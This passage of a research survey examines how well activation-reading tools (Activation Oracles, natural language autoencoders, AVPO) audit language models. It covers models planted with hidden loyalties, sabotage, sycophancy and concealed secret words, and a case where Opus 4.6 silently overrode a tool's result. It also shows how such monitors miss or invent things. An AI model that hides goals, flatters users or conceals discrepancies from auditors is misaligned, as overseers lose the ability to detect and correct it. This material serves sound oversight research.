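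A broader benchmark gives less reason to prefer activations. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B. Their agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and had one extra tool at a time. For the Activation Oracle, they collected activations from 50 general prompts and asked the oracle about every token five times.

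With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% without access to activations. It has another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, and shows the agent all the results. The tools that use internals helped on the easiest half of the models trained on documents, where they averaged 46.9% against 40.2% for chat alone. The Activation Oracle was among the best of these tools and beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. On harder models, tools that had helped elsewhere often made the agent do worse.

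The oracle's answers may have been better than these results suggest. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce accurate clues that the agent fails to use. The agent may rarely call the tool, fail to separate useful output from noise, or fail to turn a clue into a hypothesis. The benchmark therefore measures a tool together with a particular agent, and a more capable agent might get more from the same oracle.

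### From planted properties to ordinary training

How a researcher plants a property in a model strongly affects how easy it is to find. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour in half of their models with 40,000 documents that described it, and in the other half with 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it. The models trained on documents were easier to audit. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which gave Activation Oracles the differences between small models before and after fine-tuning, also argues that what interpretability tools can find in such models depends strongly on the training method. A tool with a success rate of 21% or 15% on models made one way could therefore have a quite different rate on models made another way.

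Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their fine-tuned models differ from the originals in only a few respects, while realistic training changes far more at once. This could be a serious problem when describing a difference vector. Suppose the operator's fine-tuning had also made the chatbot more formal and more likely to write lists. With two more numbers for these changes, the difference might be (0.1, 1, 4, 6), and a description of it would probably be about formality and lists. Something like this may already happen on a small scale. In the Taboo models, the descriptions tended to name the secret word and mention concealment at different positions. The researchers suggest that one strong concept crowds out the other.

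An assistant trained on the original model may also stop working. *Verbalizing Activation Differences* includes Qwen2.5-Coder, which shares an ancestor with Qwen2.5-7B but was trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. The autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B reconstructed the Coder model's activations too poorly to be usable. Even light fine-tuning of Llama-3.3-70B reduced the fraction of variance explained by the reconstructions by 0.24 to 0.39 on Taboo-related prompts. Measuring how far the activations have moved is an easy check before relying on an old assistant for a new version of the model.

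Planted properties may be harder to find than natural ones in one respect, because most of these models had learned to deny or hide what they were doing. Many faults that arise by accident are not concealed in this way. For example, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 developed its habit of replying in Russian by accident, and the autoencoder's descriptions helped researchers trace the habit to faulty training data.

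Auditing games also provide little evidence about false alarms, because there is nearly always something to find. In *AuditBench*, the agent submits ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right, so nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. A developer who got ten such guesses about an ordinary model wouldn't know whether any of them was true. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included harmless models in a test of Anthropic's own audits. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But two harmless models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and the sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they did.

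## Does the answer come from the activation, or from recovered text and borrowed knowledge?

An assistant receives activations and a question, but never the subject model's text. Even so, a correct answer doesn't establish that the assistant has reported something about the subject's internal state. The activations may contain enough of the text for the assistant to recover it (*text inversion*), and the assistant is itself a language model that can supply the rest from what it already knows.

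An answer can combine recovered text with borrowed knowledge. Li and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B process a phrase about the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, then gave the activations to a copy of Llama they had trained with Pan and colleagues' method. When they asked the copy for the monetary unit, it answered "the New Zealand dollar". The phrase doesn't contain the word "dollar", so perhaps the subject model represented the dollar as it processed the phrase. But the copy could just as well have recovered "New Zealand" from the activations and added "dollar" from its own knowledge.

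Other wordings of the question make the second explanation more likely. When the prompt began "The official currency of", the assistant named the fifty-cent coin, which only repeats the text. When given a tentative suggestion that the currency was the forint, the assistant corrected it to the New Zealand dollar. When told that it must be the shekel, the assistant agreed. The activations were the same every time, so the differences must come from the questions. This is a single example that the researchers picked. Across all six kinds of question in their test, harmless rewording had a much milder effect, lowering the trained assistant's accuracy by 0.044 on average.

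### Answering without any activations

Li and colleagues checked whether the usual test questions require more than text inversion. They gave ordinary Llama the text and the question without any activations, then compared it with the trained assistant, which received the activations at every token of the same text. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

On average across the six kinds of question, the trained assistant and the model that had only the text both scored 0.64 with Llama. With Ministral-8B, the model that had only the text scored 0.68 and the trained assistant 0.61. The untrained method, *Patchscopes*, scored 0.38 on Llama and 0.27 on Ministral. If these questions had required information found only in the subject's internal state, the model with only the text should have done worse than the trained assistant.

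This shows that the test can't distinguish between the two explanations. Either could still be true of the assistant, because the text might not be recoverable from the activations. So Li and colleagues also tried to recover it.

### Rebuilding the text and then answering

They trained a third model only to rebuild the input text, using 8.8 million passages from a collection of web search results, none of which came from the test. Given layer 15 activations at every token, it reproduced the test texts almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share. Ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the rebuilt text. The table gives the share of correct answers.

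| Question | Trained assistant, from activations | Llama, from the original text | Llama, from the rebuilt text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| The country a dish comes from | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| The company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| The constellation a star belongs to | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
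| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

So the activations carry enough text to account for most of the assistant's success. The experiment can't show that the assistant works this way, and it was trained on questions about hidden instructions, not on reconstructing text. But it wouldn't need a perfect copy, since recovering "New Zealand" is enough to answer the currency question.

The two questions about athletes are a partial exception, because there the trained assistant did better than Llama did with the rebuilt text. The assistant may have found something extra in the activations. Another possible explanation is that ordinary Llama tends to give long answers and may not reach the right word within 20 tokens. The evidence for this is weak, though, because Li and colleagues also trained a Llama on the same question-and-answer data with text in place of activations, and it scored only 0.52 on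 positions and 0.39 on sports from the rebuilt text. Ministral's assistant had hardly any advantage on positions and none on sports, so the exception may be specific to Llama. Li and colleagues write that answering from rebuilt text always wins when both methods use only layer 15, but in their own results the Llama assistant does better on the athlete questions.

Inversion recovers much less text from a single activation. Given only the last token's activation, their best model turned a phrase about moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005 into one about moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005. It kept the kind of event and the year but got the name wrong, and its BLEU score was 13. Even so, Llama could use these faulty texts to answer 44% of the questions about currencies and 49% of those about sports, though only 5% of those about constellations. *Patchscopes*, which also reads a single activation,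 scored 31%, 73% and 28% on the same tasks. Text inversion can therefore explain its score on currencies, but leaves a good part of its scores on sports and constellations unexplained.

That comparison favours *Patchscopes*, which inserts the activation at each of the assistant's 32 layers in turn and is marked correct if any of the 32 outputs contains the answer. It did much worse when it read only layer 15 and wrote to a single layer.

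### What "privileged" can mean

Li and colleagues call information *privileged* when someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They borrow the word from philosophy, where a person's knowledge of their own mind is privileged because others can't observe that mind directly.

The definition needs some care when applied to activations. An activation $h$ depends on only two things, the text $x$ and the model's weights $\theta$:

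$$h = f(x, \theta)$$

Anyone who has the text $x$ and the weights $\theta$ can compute the activation $h$ exactly, so strictly speaking $h$ contains no further information. A reading of $h$ is valuable for the part that comes from the weights. In the coin example, "New Zealand" comes from $x$, while the dollar, if the activation represents it, comes from $\theta$.

This is why answers are hard to interpret when the assistant is a copy of the subject. Its weights are nearly the same, so it can produce "the dollar" without reading the activation, and the answer will usually match the fact stored in the subject's weights. A test that distinguishes reading the activation from recalling a fact needs facts that are in the subject's weights but not in the assistant's.

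### People whom only the subject model knows

For such a test, Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a dataset about 72 made-up people. Each person has a country and a favourite food, drink, kind of music, sport and board game. Other language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the subject model learned the facts from these texts. The assistant had no access to these texts.

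In the test, the subject processes only a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz". The assistant receives the subject's activations and has to say where Aziz comes from or what he likes to eat. Even if the assistant recovers the text perfectly, the text gives it only a name.

A name can still be a strong clue, so they made one version in which the facts suit the name, one in which the facts are shuffled among the people, and one in which both the names and the facts are invented. The scores are averages over the six attributes for Llama.

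| Version | Example | Trained assistant, from activations | Llama, from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan and likes cricket | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz is from France and likes skiing | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria and likes Zephyrball | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The assistant appeared fairly accurate when a stereotype was enough to produce the right answer. It got 72% of the countries right in the plausible version and 3% in the shuffled one. In the fantasy version it got no answers right, although the subject model could complete sentences about these people with 50% to 92% accuracy, depending on the attribute.

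*Patchscopes* seemed to do better on the shuffled facts, scoring 0.24 for sports and 0.27 for board games. To see whether its 32 attempts explained this, Li and colleagues gave a Llama model only the text and 32 attempts, again counting any correct answer as a success. It scored 0.19 on both. There are few popular sports, so 32 guesses cover many of them.

The assistant read a subject model that had learned false facts, such as that Mohammad Aziz is French. Its answers about countries matched what the subject had learned only 3% of the time, but 94% of the time they matched the plausible facts, which the subject had never been taught. The assistant was reporting the country anyone would guess from the name.

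Li and colleagues conclude that the assistant relied on its own knowledge. That is the most likely explanation, but the subject model is also a Llama, and fine-tuning it on an unusual fact doesn't erase what it associates with the name. Its activations may well have represented "Pakistani name" more strongly than "from France", in which case the assistant described them correctly but missed the fact being tested. The subject had also read only Aziz's name, and it may not retrieve his country until the text calls for it.

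The zeros in the fantasy version are even harder to interpret. To answer correctly, the assistant would have to produce "Zephyrball", a word it has never seen, from a direction created by fine-tuning another model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* distinguishes between a concept being present in an activation and the assistant being able to put it into words. A score of zero can occur because the concept is absent or because the assistant can't express it.

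### Teaching the assistant the same world

Li and colleagues then enlarged the fantasy version to 200 people, with at most ten possible values for each attribute, so that the assistant could at least learn the words. They fine-tuned the subject on all 200 people and the assistant on 160, then tested the assistant on the remaining 40, where it averaged 0.24 over the six attributes. A linear probe trained on the subject's activations for the same 160 people averaged 0.25 on the same 40.

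It isn't clear that either of them was reading much from the activations. With ten equally common values, a guess would be right 10% of the time, and more often if some values are more common. With 40 people, one attribute's score has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Both results could come from a weak signal in the activations or from lucky guesses from a short list.

A further experiment suggests that the guessing is a more serious problem. The subject was an ordinary Llama, and only the assistant had been trained on the invented world of Veloria. An assistant that faithfully reported what the subject had learned should have scored zero, but this one averaged 0.27. It received activations from a subject that had only processed people's names, and it answered from the facts it had itself learned about those people or from what it had learned about likely answers. An auditor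 who didn't know how the two models differed would have wrongly concluded that the subject had learned those facts.

In a reversed version of the experiment, the subject read a shuffled list of a person's attributes ending in "Their name is", and the assistant had to get the name from the activations. An untrained *Patchscopes*-style assistant, which had learned only the plausible facts, never produced a full correct name, but from the last few layers it produced part of the name in up to 14% of cases. The name wasn't in the text and the assistant hadn't learned to connect it with these attributes, so the information must have come from the subject. Li and colleagues explain that at those layers the subject is about to write the first name, so inserting its activation at the same layer of a closely related model lets that model write it instead. The logit lens would recover this information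 equally well.

### Activation Oracles on a rebuilt PersonaQA

Karvonen and colleagues responded to the challenge with Activation Oracles. The original dataset wasn't public, so they built their own with advice from its creators. They used only the shuffled version, which avoids stereotypes but keeps to ordinary words already in an assistant's vocabulary. Their dataset has 100 people and 500 texts about each. They fine-tuned four subject models on it, but each oracle had been trained only on the unmodified model.

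On the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained copy to about 14% for an oracle trained on the full mixture. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35%. The oracle had no knowledge of these people, and the text contained only a name. If the gain is real, it contradicts the strongest form of Li and colleagues' conclusion, that an assistant must have learned the same facts as its subject before it can report them.

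The gain could come from guessing. If 14 of the 100 people like football, an oracle that always answers "football" will be right 14% of the time on that question without using the activations. An untrained copy might have the same information about football's popularity but score lower because it rambles instead of answering, which training fixes. A better comparison would be the same oracle reading the original model's activations for the same names. The original model has no information about these people, so the oracle's score would show how well it does by guessing.

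Success on a yes-or-no version of the test is harder to explain by guessing, because half of the correct answers are "no" and always answering "yes" would score only 50%. On all four models, the oracles clearly beat both *Patchscopes* and assistants trained only on Pan and colleagues' questions. For Llama and Qwen, they also beat the fine-tuned subject itself. The subjects correctly answered more than 80% of open questions like "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?", but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions like "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?"

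Karvonen and colleagues take this brittleness as a sign that the facts may not be firmly represented in the activations, which would limit any method that reads them. This is a fair defence of the 14%. They also point to Li and colleagues' linear probe, which reached only 25%. That comparison is weaker because the probe used different models and data and chose from at most ten answers. In the rebuilt dataset, too few people share a favourite food or sport (often three to five) to train a probe, so nobody knows what a good score would be.

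The two versions differ in other ways that could matter. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned their subjects to write a whole biography in reply to just a name. That training encourages a model to retrieve all six facts as soon as it processes the name, which probably makes them easier to read there. They also trained their oracles on far more examples than Li and colleagues used for their assistant, and all four subjects were either much larger than Llama-3.1-8B or from a different model family. The difference between near-chance scores and 14% therefore can't be attributed to better training alone.

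The 35% for Claude deserves less weight than its size suggests. Every way of training the Claude oracle gave the same score within the margin of error, so the result doesn't support using the varied training mixture. The Claude oracles also differed from the others in several ways. For example, they read only one middle layer, and for context prediction they learned to predict only earlier tokens. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that either these differences or the way Claude absorbed the facts may explain the gap.

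Most likely, some of what fine-tuning adds to a model reaches an assistant that lacks it, but on this test most of it does not. The secret-word experiments suggest the same.

### Controls, and what each rules out

A researcher can check most of these doubts by running a control alongside the main test. The last column lists what the researcher can rule out if the assistant does clearly better than the control or, in the last row, if the assistant's answers follow the subject's knowledge.

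| Control | What the researcher does | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No activation | Asks the question and leaves the placeholders as they are | The question gives the answer away, or a stock answer is usually right |
| Activation from another prompt | Inserts activations from a different item in the same test | Any activation of this general kind would have produced the answer |
| Text-only baseline | Gives a model the subject's text and the question | The text and ordinary knowledge are enough |
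| Inversion baseline | Rebuilds the text from the same activations and answers from that | The text that these activations carry is enough |
| Mismatched knowledge | Chooses a subject and an assistant that know different things | The assistant supplied the fact itself |

Suppose an assistant correctly answers 60% of questions about what the hotel chatbot will recommend. It gets 35% with no activation and 36% with activations from other customers' conversations. A copy of the chatbot that has the text gets 58%. The assistant is using the activations, since they raise its accuracy by about 25 percentage points. But it scores only 2 points higher than the copy with the text, and a difference that small could easily be noise. If the researcher had run only the first two controls, the result would have looked like a clear success.

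Activations from another prompt make a better control when the two prompts are more similar. Replacing the hotel conversation with a page of computer code shows only that the assistant can tell hotels from code. To test whether it can tell which hotel the operator prefers, researchers can use a conversation in which the operator favours the Bela Vista. A closely matched prompt would also have been a useful control in Huang and colleagues' test with the prime numbers, where "yes" was always correct.

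The text-only baseline depends on which model reads the text. A much stronger model may work out from the text what the assistant found in the activations, which shows that the information was available but not that a copy of the subject could have used it. An ordinary copy is at a disadvantage because the assistant has been trained to answer questions and the copy hasn't. The fairest baseline is a copy trained on the same questions, with text in place of activations.

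*Building Better Activation Oracles* warns against comparing an oracle given only one activation with a model given the whole text. In its test on abandoned lines of reasoning, the same oracle did worse than plain Qwen3-8B when given one activation but better when given 50. But recovering the text is also easier from 50 activations, so that comparison needs a text-inversion baseline.

An inversion baseline is informative only if the model that rebuilds the text doesn't see the question. Otherwise it can include an answer in the text. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which an adapter converts the activation at the last token into several soft tokens and a second model turns them into text without receiving any question. Even then, the rebuilt text may contain something the subject added, such as the Emirates Stadium in place of Pizza Hut Park, and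 a model that answers from it would still be using the subject's internal state. Li and colleagues think this unlikely to matter much, because they trained their model to reproduce the input exactly.

Mismatched knowledge is the most demanding control and the only one in the table that addresses borrowed facts. It can be run without invented people. Li and colleagues suggest using events from after the assistant's training data ends but before the subject's does, or inputs on which the two models give different answers. If the assistant's answer moves towards the subject's when it receives the subject's activations, the assistant is probably reading them.

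Another version of this control changes only the subject and keeps the text and the verbalizer the same. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this with fine-tuned models that each hide a different secret word. All three models built from the same original get the same user message and surrounding markers, but the verbalizer gives three different answers. Since $x$ is fixed and only $\theta$ changes, neither recovered text nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain the differences. This is strong evidence that the verbalizer reads these secret words from the activations, where fine-tuning has pushed them into many positions. It doesn't show that the verbalizer also reads the subject when it describes the state of an ordinary conversation.

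### When recovered text is worth having

Text inversion is a problem only when someone mistakes it for something else. If the prompt is missing, recovering it may be the whole purpose. In Gressel and colleagues' experiments, for example, the monitor has a chatbot's reply but not the operator's hidden instructions. A list of those instructions provides a good deal of information, whether or not the chatbot was following them.

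Li and colleagues note that questions answerable from the input text can still reveal whether a model removes information about that text as it processes it. If a reader can recover a customer's name from layer 5 but not from layer 25, the later layers have probably discarded it, or at least moved it to other tokens. Because near-perfect reconstruction is possible, a company that stores the full activations of a confidential conversation, or sends them to an outside auditor, has in effect stored or sent the conversation.

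In most audits, though, the auditor already has the text, so an answer that merely restates it uses a lot of computation and risks adding errors. *Building Better Activation Oracles* concedes that in many settings, reading the model's written reasoning gives the same insight as the oracle. Recovered text is least useful for finding out what the subject believes, because the assistant's guess and the subject's belief agree in ordinary cases but differ in unusual ones. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a model has come to think that Mohammad Aziz is French learns nothing from an assistant that recovers his name and answers "Pakistan".

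## Invented, vague and missing answers

Answers based on recovered text or borrowed knowledge are often true, but assistants also give answers that match neither the text nor the facts. In one test, the subject model was working out how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan. An Activation Oracle reported that the model was considering "the number of eggs laid by the first and second hens". This is a *confabulation*, a specific but false statement that sounds like an answer.

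Other answers are too vague to be wrong. The same oracle was asked whether a model was unsure about something, and it answered that the model was uncertain about the accuracy of its initial calculation. That answer would fit almost any arithmetic problem.

An assistant can also leave out something that the activation contains. In Chalnev's test, the descriptions never gave the result that Qwen was about to write, although a probe on the same activations always found its first digit. Omissions are the hardest failure to notice because nothing in the answer looks wrong. Researchers need a second method, or a fact they planted, to find one.

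### What training rewards

Question-answering assistants learn to reproduce prepared answers, nearly all of which are definite statements. Suppose the question is which city a customer asked about, but the activation contains no trace of it. In similar training examples, the answer was Porto 40% of the time, Lisbon 30% and Faro 30%. The assistant minimizes its average loss by giving the three cities those probabilities. Moving half of its probability to "I can't tell" would halve the probability of each correct answer and raise the loss by log 2, or about 0.69, on every example, so the assistant learns to name a city. A reader who sees only "The customer asked about Porto" can't tell whether the assistant gave that answer a probability of 0.4 or 0.99.

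Questions that suggest an answer can make invention worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a version of Claude Opus 4.6 to answer questions about activations, then asked it why the subject model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks. The trained model answered that users choose the name "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable. Rewording a question also shifted the scores of such models by about 10% in either direction.

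Vague answers come partly from the training labels. In one of Pan and colleagues' training examples, the question is how the chatbot engages the user. The prepared answer mentions paradoxes about quantum mechanics, which the assistant can only get from the activations, and then adds "sparking curiosity and deeper inquiry". That ending would suit nearly any conversation, so the assistant can learn to produce it without reading the activations. When the activations don't contain the specific part, the assistant still gets some credit for the general part.

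Omissions come partly from gaps in the training data. Activation Oracles are trained on hidden instructions, film reviews and nearby words, and little of this requires them to report the result of an unfinished sum. A natural language autoencoder isn't trained on a set list of topics, but Bazzani and Mossing found that long training can make it worse at some auditing tasks, possibly because it drops information that contributes little to reconstructing the activation.

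### Testing the released oracles on safety tasks

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), the conference version of *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues had released for Qwen3, without further training and mostly on Qwen3-32B. The oracles were first asked general questions at 77 points in 33 pieces of the model's reasoning. Claude Opus judged 49.4% of the answers vague or generic.

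They then designed three tasks in which recovering nearby text wouldn't help.

**Predicting a number.** Qwen had to answer an arithmetic problem without writing out any reasoning. The oracle read activations from before the answer and had to predict the number. It replied "10" to one wording of its question and usually "12" to another, whatever the problem, even for 1 + 1. Its replies evidently depended on the wording rather than the activations. The researchers point out that the right number might still have ranked high among the oracle's possible answers, which they didn't check. Qwen also may not have worked out the harder answers, such as −8,369, in advance, though difficulty doesn't explain the failure on 1 + 1.

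**Detecting sycophancy.** The researchers found about 200 questions on which Qwen switched from answer A to answer B when the user expressed a preference, and its written reasoning defended B without mentioning the user. A good oracle would report the user's influence in those replies and not in the others. The oracle reached an AUROC of 0.60 when given the whole reply, and did little better than chance at most other positions. A probe reached 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training data, so 0.77 is probably too high.

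The test set had only ten prompts with the hint and ten without. If each prompt counts once, an AUROC of 0.60 has a margin of error of about 0.25, so it is weak evidence either way. *Building Better Activation Oracles* also disputes the result. Oracles for Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. Suppose an oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 for sycophantic replies and 0.1 for the rest. It will always answer "No" and be right half the time, yet its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. On a similar task, the original oracle for the smaller Qwen3-8B had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83. The bias toward "No" can't fully explain the earlier result, which was already an AUROC, unless the researchers calculated it from the stated answers alone.

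**Finding what is missing.** Each of 25 puzzles had a complete version and a version missing a key fact. One incomplete puzzle gave a swimming pool's area but not its length or width. The researchers picked 54 neutral phrases from Qwen's reasoning about the complete puzzles, such as "That means we only need to", and forced Qwen to write the same phrases while it worked on the incomplete ones. The oracle received only the activations from these phrases. It should have said that nothing was missing from the complete puzzles and named the missing fact for the incomplete ones.

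The oracle answered that information was missing in 59% of the complete cases and 57% of the incomplete ones, and it gave the same answer for both cases in 53 of the 54 pairs. It identified the missing fact at most once. This is good evidence that its answers depended on the words, but weaker evidence that it overlooked something, because the researchers report no probe showing that activations at such bland phrases contain information about the gap in the puzzle.

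In a fourth task, the oracle had to explain why Qwen was about to abandon a line of reasoning. A useful answer would name the specific doubt. Across 2,300 such moments, about 10% of the answers were correct and specific. After the researchers removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text, about 5% remained. They also planted a different mistake earlier in the reasoning while keeping the words at the reading point the same. The oracle changed its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases, each time by repeating a keyword from just before that point. These tests gave the oracle only a handful of activations. In later tests, oracles given 20 or more activations explained such changes of course considerably better, so the 5% probably understates what the method can do.

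The oracles did better at easier tasks. They detected when the researchers had nudged Qwen towards talking like a pirate, even when the nudge was too slight for a language model to find any change in Qwen's text. They also chose the right reason for a change of course from four options 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a model that was given only the words at the reading point. However, there were only 15 questions, so the oracles' lead was about three questions.

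The researchers say the study made them meaningfully less confident in the released oracles as general safety tools. They also say they may have evaluated the oracles wrongly or used them for the wrong things, and that the limitations look fixable.

### A benchmark for better oracles

AObench, the set of tests in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, turns many of these complaints into scores. It has eleven parts:

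- Four parts come from the tasks above: predicting a number, detecting sycophancy, finding missing information and anticipating a change of course.
- Two reuse Karvonen and colleagues' tests of secret words and invented people.
- One asks what answer the subject would give to an exam question if someone interrupted its reasoning.
- Two look for invention. A language model judges whether the oracle's account is obviously wrong given the context, and whether it has the wrong subject altogether, as with the ice cubes and the hens.
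- One measures vagueness. The judge decides whether an answer is concrete, specific to the problem and possible to disprove.
- One supplies activations from identical words in different contexts and checks whether the answers differ in a meaningful way.

The last part is a fairly clean test of whether an oracle uses the activations, and the improved oracles did substantially better on it. The test doesn't measure accuracy, since two different answers can both be wrong.

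The combined hallucination score averages four parts: two that test for invention, one for number prediction and one for missing information. It therefore mixes inventing things with failing to find them. An oracle that declined to guess a number would avoid a false statement but presumably get no credit for declining.

The new training questions at first made hallucination worse. The researchers attribute this to more specific answers, which contain more claims that the judge can mark as false. The remaining changes then improved the score from 68.8% to 84.6%. The 68.8% seems to be the reduced score after the first change, so the gain over the original oracle is probably smaller. On vagueness, where guessing counts as 0, the score rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is a large relative gain but still low.

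The researchers describe the gains in capability as marginal and the gains in usability as substantial. This seems fair, since an oracle that gives definite answers is easier to check even when it is only slightly more capable. They also warn that the judge is noisy and that several scores depend on the wording of the prompt. The conference abstract of *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that supplying activations from several layers lowered the training loss without improving test results much, whereas the full paper credits the extra layers with part of the reduction in vagueness.

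The researchers tried to train these faults away directly by rewarding answers that were specific, weren't obviously wrong and changed when the activations changed. The results were disappointing, as some scores improved and others fell. The main obstacle was that the judge couldn't reliably tell good answers from bad ones, even with written criteria.

### Right theme, wrong details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied which claims in natural language autoencoders' descriptions tend to be false. They ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary text, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims about the text from each description and judge whether the text supported them. Claims about the theme were true more often than claims about names, dates or quotations. For example, a description might correctly say that a passage concerns Korea's Joseon dynasty but wrongly add that it mentions a certain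 king. Most false claims had at least some connection to the passage.

Repetition is a second clue that a claim is true. The researchers generated descriptions at the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim at the final token had also appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. But the ten descriptions aren't independent, because neighbouring activations contain much of the same information and the same verbalizer describes them all, so it can repeat a mistake. General claims are also more likely both to recur and to be true, so repetition may partly measure vagueness.

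The researchers applied both rules of thumb when they audited Opus 4.6. A user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and went back to that answer. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers concluded that Opus had registered the discrepancy at that point and had not been planning to deceive anyone.

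They checked the first part of this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Opus read the problem, and it contributed more to the output than a feature for 92 that was active on the tool's result. This is good evidence that Opus relied on its own earlier answer.

The conclusion about deception is less secure, because it assumes that the earlier descriptions would have mentioned any plan to deceive. In the same paper's blackmail test, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned less often than Opus's own replies that Opus suspected a test. This is partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long reply, but the descriptions didn't mention the suspicion even at tokens right next to where Opus had written it.

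These rules of thumb also come from claims that anyone can check against the text. There is no comparable test for claims about what the model thinks, so nobody knows whether "the model suspects a trick" counts as a reliable theme or an unreliable detail.

### Preferring the better reconstruction

In September 2026, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* introduced AVPO, a method meant to reduce invented answers by splitting the task between two models. The first, called the inverter, reconstructs a text from the activation at the text's last token, without access to the question. The second answers the question from the reconstruction alone. A user can read the reconstruction to check whether it supports the answer.

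The inverter first learns from ordinary examples of activations and texts. This treats every word as equally important, so the researchers add *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. The inverter writes eight reconstructions of each text, and software scores them with

$$R = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A$$

$G$ and $D$ measure how well another language model can use the reconstruction to answer a question about the gist and a question about a detail, respectively. $A$ is the F1 score for the names and numbers in the reconstruction, compared with those in the original, so leaving out a name scores better than inventing one. For example, the two names in the hotel prompt are Aurora and Porto. A reconstruction with "Porto" and "Ritz" gets half of its names right and finds half of the original ones, so $A$ is 0.5. Without "Ritz", all of its names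 are right and $A$ rises to 0.67.

From the scored reconstructions, the researchers choose a better one, $z^+$, and a worse one, $z^-$. Training then minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(z^+)}{p_0(z^+)} - \log\frac{p(z^-)}{p_0(z^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the inverter now assigns to a text, $p_0$ is the probability it assigned before this round, $\sigma$ converts any number to a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss falls as the better text becomes more likely than it was before the round and the worse text becomes less likely. The judge's task is easier here than in the failed attempts with Activation Oracles, because it can compare each output with the original text.

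With Llama-3.1-8B as the subject and the smaller Qwen3-4B as the inverter, the average score on the gist and detail questions rose from 0.389 to 0.624 after four rounds. LatentQA scored 0.475 and an Activation Oracle 0.423. In a separate comparison, training only on the better reconstructions, without the worse ones for contrast, barely helped. But the language model that graded the gist and detail questions also supplied the training rewards, so some of the gain may come from learning what it scores highly. The share of very repetitive outputs also rose, from 1.5% to 36.6%.

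A second test used a different grader and unfamiliar material, including 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' notes. Llama read its own activations. The last row of the table shows how the answering model did with no information about the patient.

| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Age within two years | Correct sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracle | 1% | 99% | 33% | 99% |
| LatentQA | 9% | 90% | 39% | 100% |
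| AVPO, before preference training | 0% | 6% | 49% | 96% |
| AVPO, after four rounds | 3% | 10% | 27% | 70% |
| No information | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

AVPO hardly ever recovered a name, but it rarely invented one either. The rate of invention was already low before preference training began, so the likely reason is the two-stage design. An assistant asked for a patient's name will produce one, whereas a model that answers from a written text can detect that the text doesn't contain a name.

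Preference training also made the method worse at identifying the patient's age and sex. For sex, the final version did no better than the answering model given no information, although the activations clearly contained the answer. The rewards had seldom depended on such facts. The final version was better at identifying the main complaint, and on a separate set of harmful requests it identified the intent in 77% of cases, compared with 57% for LatentQA. In effect, AVPO reduced the number of invented details but increased the number of missing ones. This is usually better for an auditor, who can look for a missing name but may act on a false one.

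### Blind spots for particular concepts

An assistant can also lose the ability to report one concept while still reporting others. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (July 2026) trained oracles on activations from models hiding a secret word. An oracle generally became worse at naming the word hidden by the model it was trained on, and did better on models hiding other words. Probes could still find the word inside the oracle, so the information had reached the oracle but was missing from its answer.

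The oracle may have learned to disregard the word because it was present throughout training but was almost never the right answer. The experiments cover five words and one small model, and nobody knows whether a hidden goal would have the same effect. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about training an oracle on the same model it will be used to audit. An oracle trained on the original version of the model did much better in the clearest case.

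### How far to trust a stated answer

None of these assistants gives a confidence level with its answers. Confidence levels are *calibrated* if they match the success rate, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Users can try to estimate a confidence level from the probabilities the assistant computed when generating the answer, which contain information that its wording doesn't show.

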